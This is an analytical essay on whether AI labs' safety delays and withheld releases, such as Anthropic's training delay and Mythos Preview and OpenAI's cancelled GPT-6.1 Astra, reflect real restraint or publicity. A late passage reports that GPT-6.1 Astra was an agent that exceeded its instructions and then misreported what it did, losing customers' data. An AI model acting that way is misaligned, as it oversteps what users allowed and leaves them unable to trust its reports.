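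#### What six weeks cost

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also said that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about an eighth of a 12-month lead.

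Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length, although he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, and the training run can use those improvements when it starts.

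Both assessments could be right, because a six-week delay to one product can reduce a company's sales while hardly changing when the most dangerous systems appear.

Lifland expects a larger effect from a less prominent promise in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland's forecasting model suggests that if the company did this throughout a period of very rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they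 come from a model of events that nobody has observed.

According to Nolan, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves may be a bigger loss to the company than the delay itself, because those people would otherwise have worked on its products, and the company described the first group's move as indefinite.

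In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and he added that progress would "still seem fast". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations with China.

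Amodei and Lifland agree more about who should be able to stop a model. Amodei proposes giving the government power to block commercial releases as well as training and internal use, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland considers government power better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own, but expects any process to produce contested judgements because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

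### Whether a safety body overruled anyone

In each of these cases, a company acted on a safety concern despite some disadvantage to itself. No chief executive is known to have wanted to go ahead and been overruled. Anthropic's chief executive was one of the two people who approved the treatment of Opus 4, and he announced the November delays himself. No body with a veto imposed the restriction on Mythos Preview. OpenAI's leadership had the final say on GPT-6.1 Astra.

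The strongest evidence to the contrary is that the safety committee of OpenAI's board twice formally requested delays for earlier models. If the executives wanted to launch on time, the committee prevailed, at least on the date. But in his testimony, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, did not describe Altman arguing for a launch and the committee refusing.

A list of held releases can also make safety staff seem more powerful than they are. Suppose a company's safety team recommends holding back 20 models, and the chief executive agrees in 15 cases and releases the other five. If the company announces only the holds, outsiders won't know that the chief executive ever overruled the team. They would need to know about all 20 recommendations to judge how much influence the team has.

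An executive may publicly back a delay after a long internal argument, and a company has little reason to disclose that its chief executive had to give way. Jain's role in explaining the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with such an argument, but it is equally consistent with Altman having read the results and agreed within minutes.

### Publicity, capacity and faulty products

Critics have distrusted this kind of restraint since at least February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. They accused the company of seeking attention. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells investors and customers that the model is powerful. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

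The circumstances of Anthropic's November announcement gave sceptics some grounds for doubt. The company had listed its shares 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. On the day of the announcement, the shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, according to ABC News. Anthropic was also under pressure from former allies. A few days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the listing more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters.

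The share price is poor evidence of motive, though. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them and some experts doubted them, but investors may have bought shares because of them. Investors may also have liked the safety news even if Anthropic had not expected them to.

The financial evidence suggests that OpenAI did not cancel the product to attract interest. Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and that OpenAI would have known this before it announced the cancellation. Losing a product just before its own conference was also a poor way to attract interest. Jackson thinks that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, regardless of what their companies gain from saying so.

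Publicity is part of Anthropic's stated plan. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the idea that a company can raise standards across the industry if it is rewarded for acting responsibly. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says competitors then become much more interested in that practice. On this view, a delay that nobody heard about would do less good. The fact that Anthropic benefited from the attention therefore proves little. It matters more whether Anthropic also accepts delays that bring no such benefit.

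Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, some observers suspected that it lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone anyway. The model's price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, which slightly supports this suspicion because it suggests that the model was expensive to run. But a company that was only short of chips would probably have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic gave much of the access away to organisations that repair widely used software, as one would expect if its stated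 reason was the main one. Both reasons could also have contributed, since a shortage would have made caution an easier choice.

A shortage of computing power explains the other cases less well. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT within weeks, so it presumably expected to have enough to run the model. Anthropic's training delay freed some computing power for other work until January, but a shortage would be an unlikely reason to move more than 100 people to safety and security.

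A simpler commercial explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is that the model was faulty. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and a business that lost data this way might sue. OpenAI had a reason to cancel the launch even if it cared only about its customers and its reputation. Mythos Preview is a harder test of a company's restraint, because many customers would have paid for the ability that made it dangerous.

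In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to start the delayed training run. By then the announcement will be old news, and a rival may be close to launching a stronger model. If the security work is unfinished and Anthropic extends the delay despite that competition, publicity will be a much less convincing explanation for its decision.
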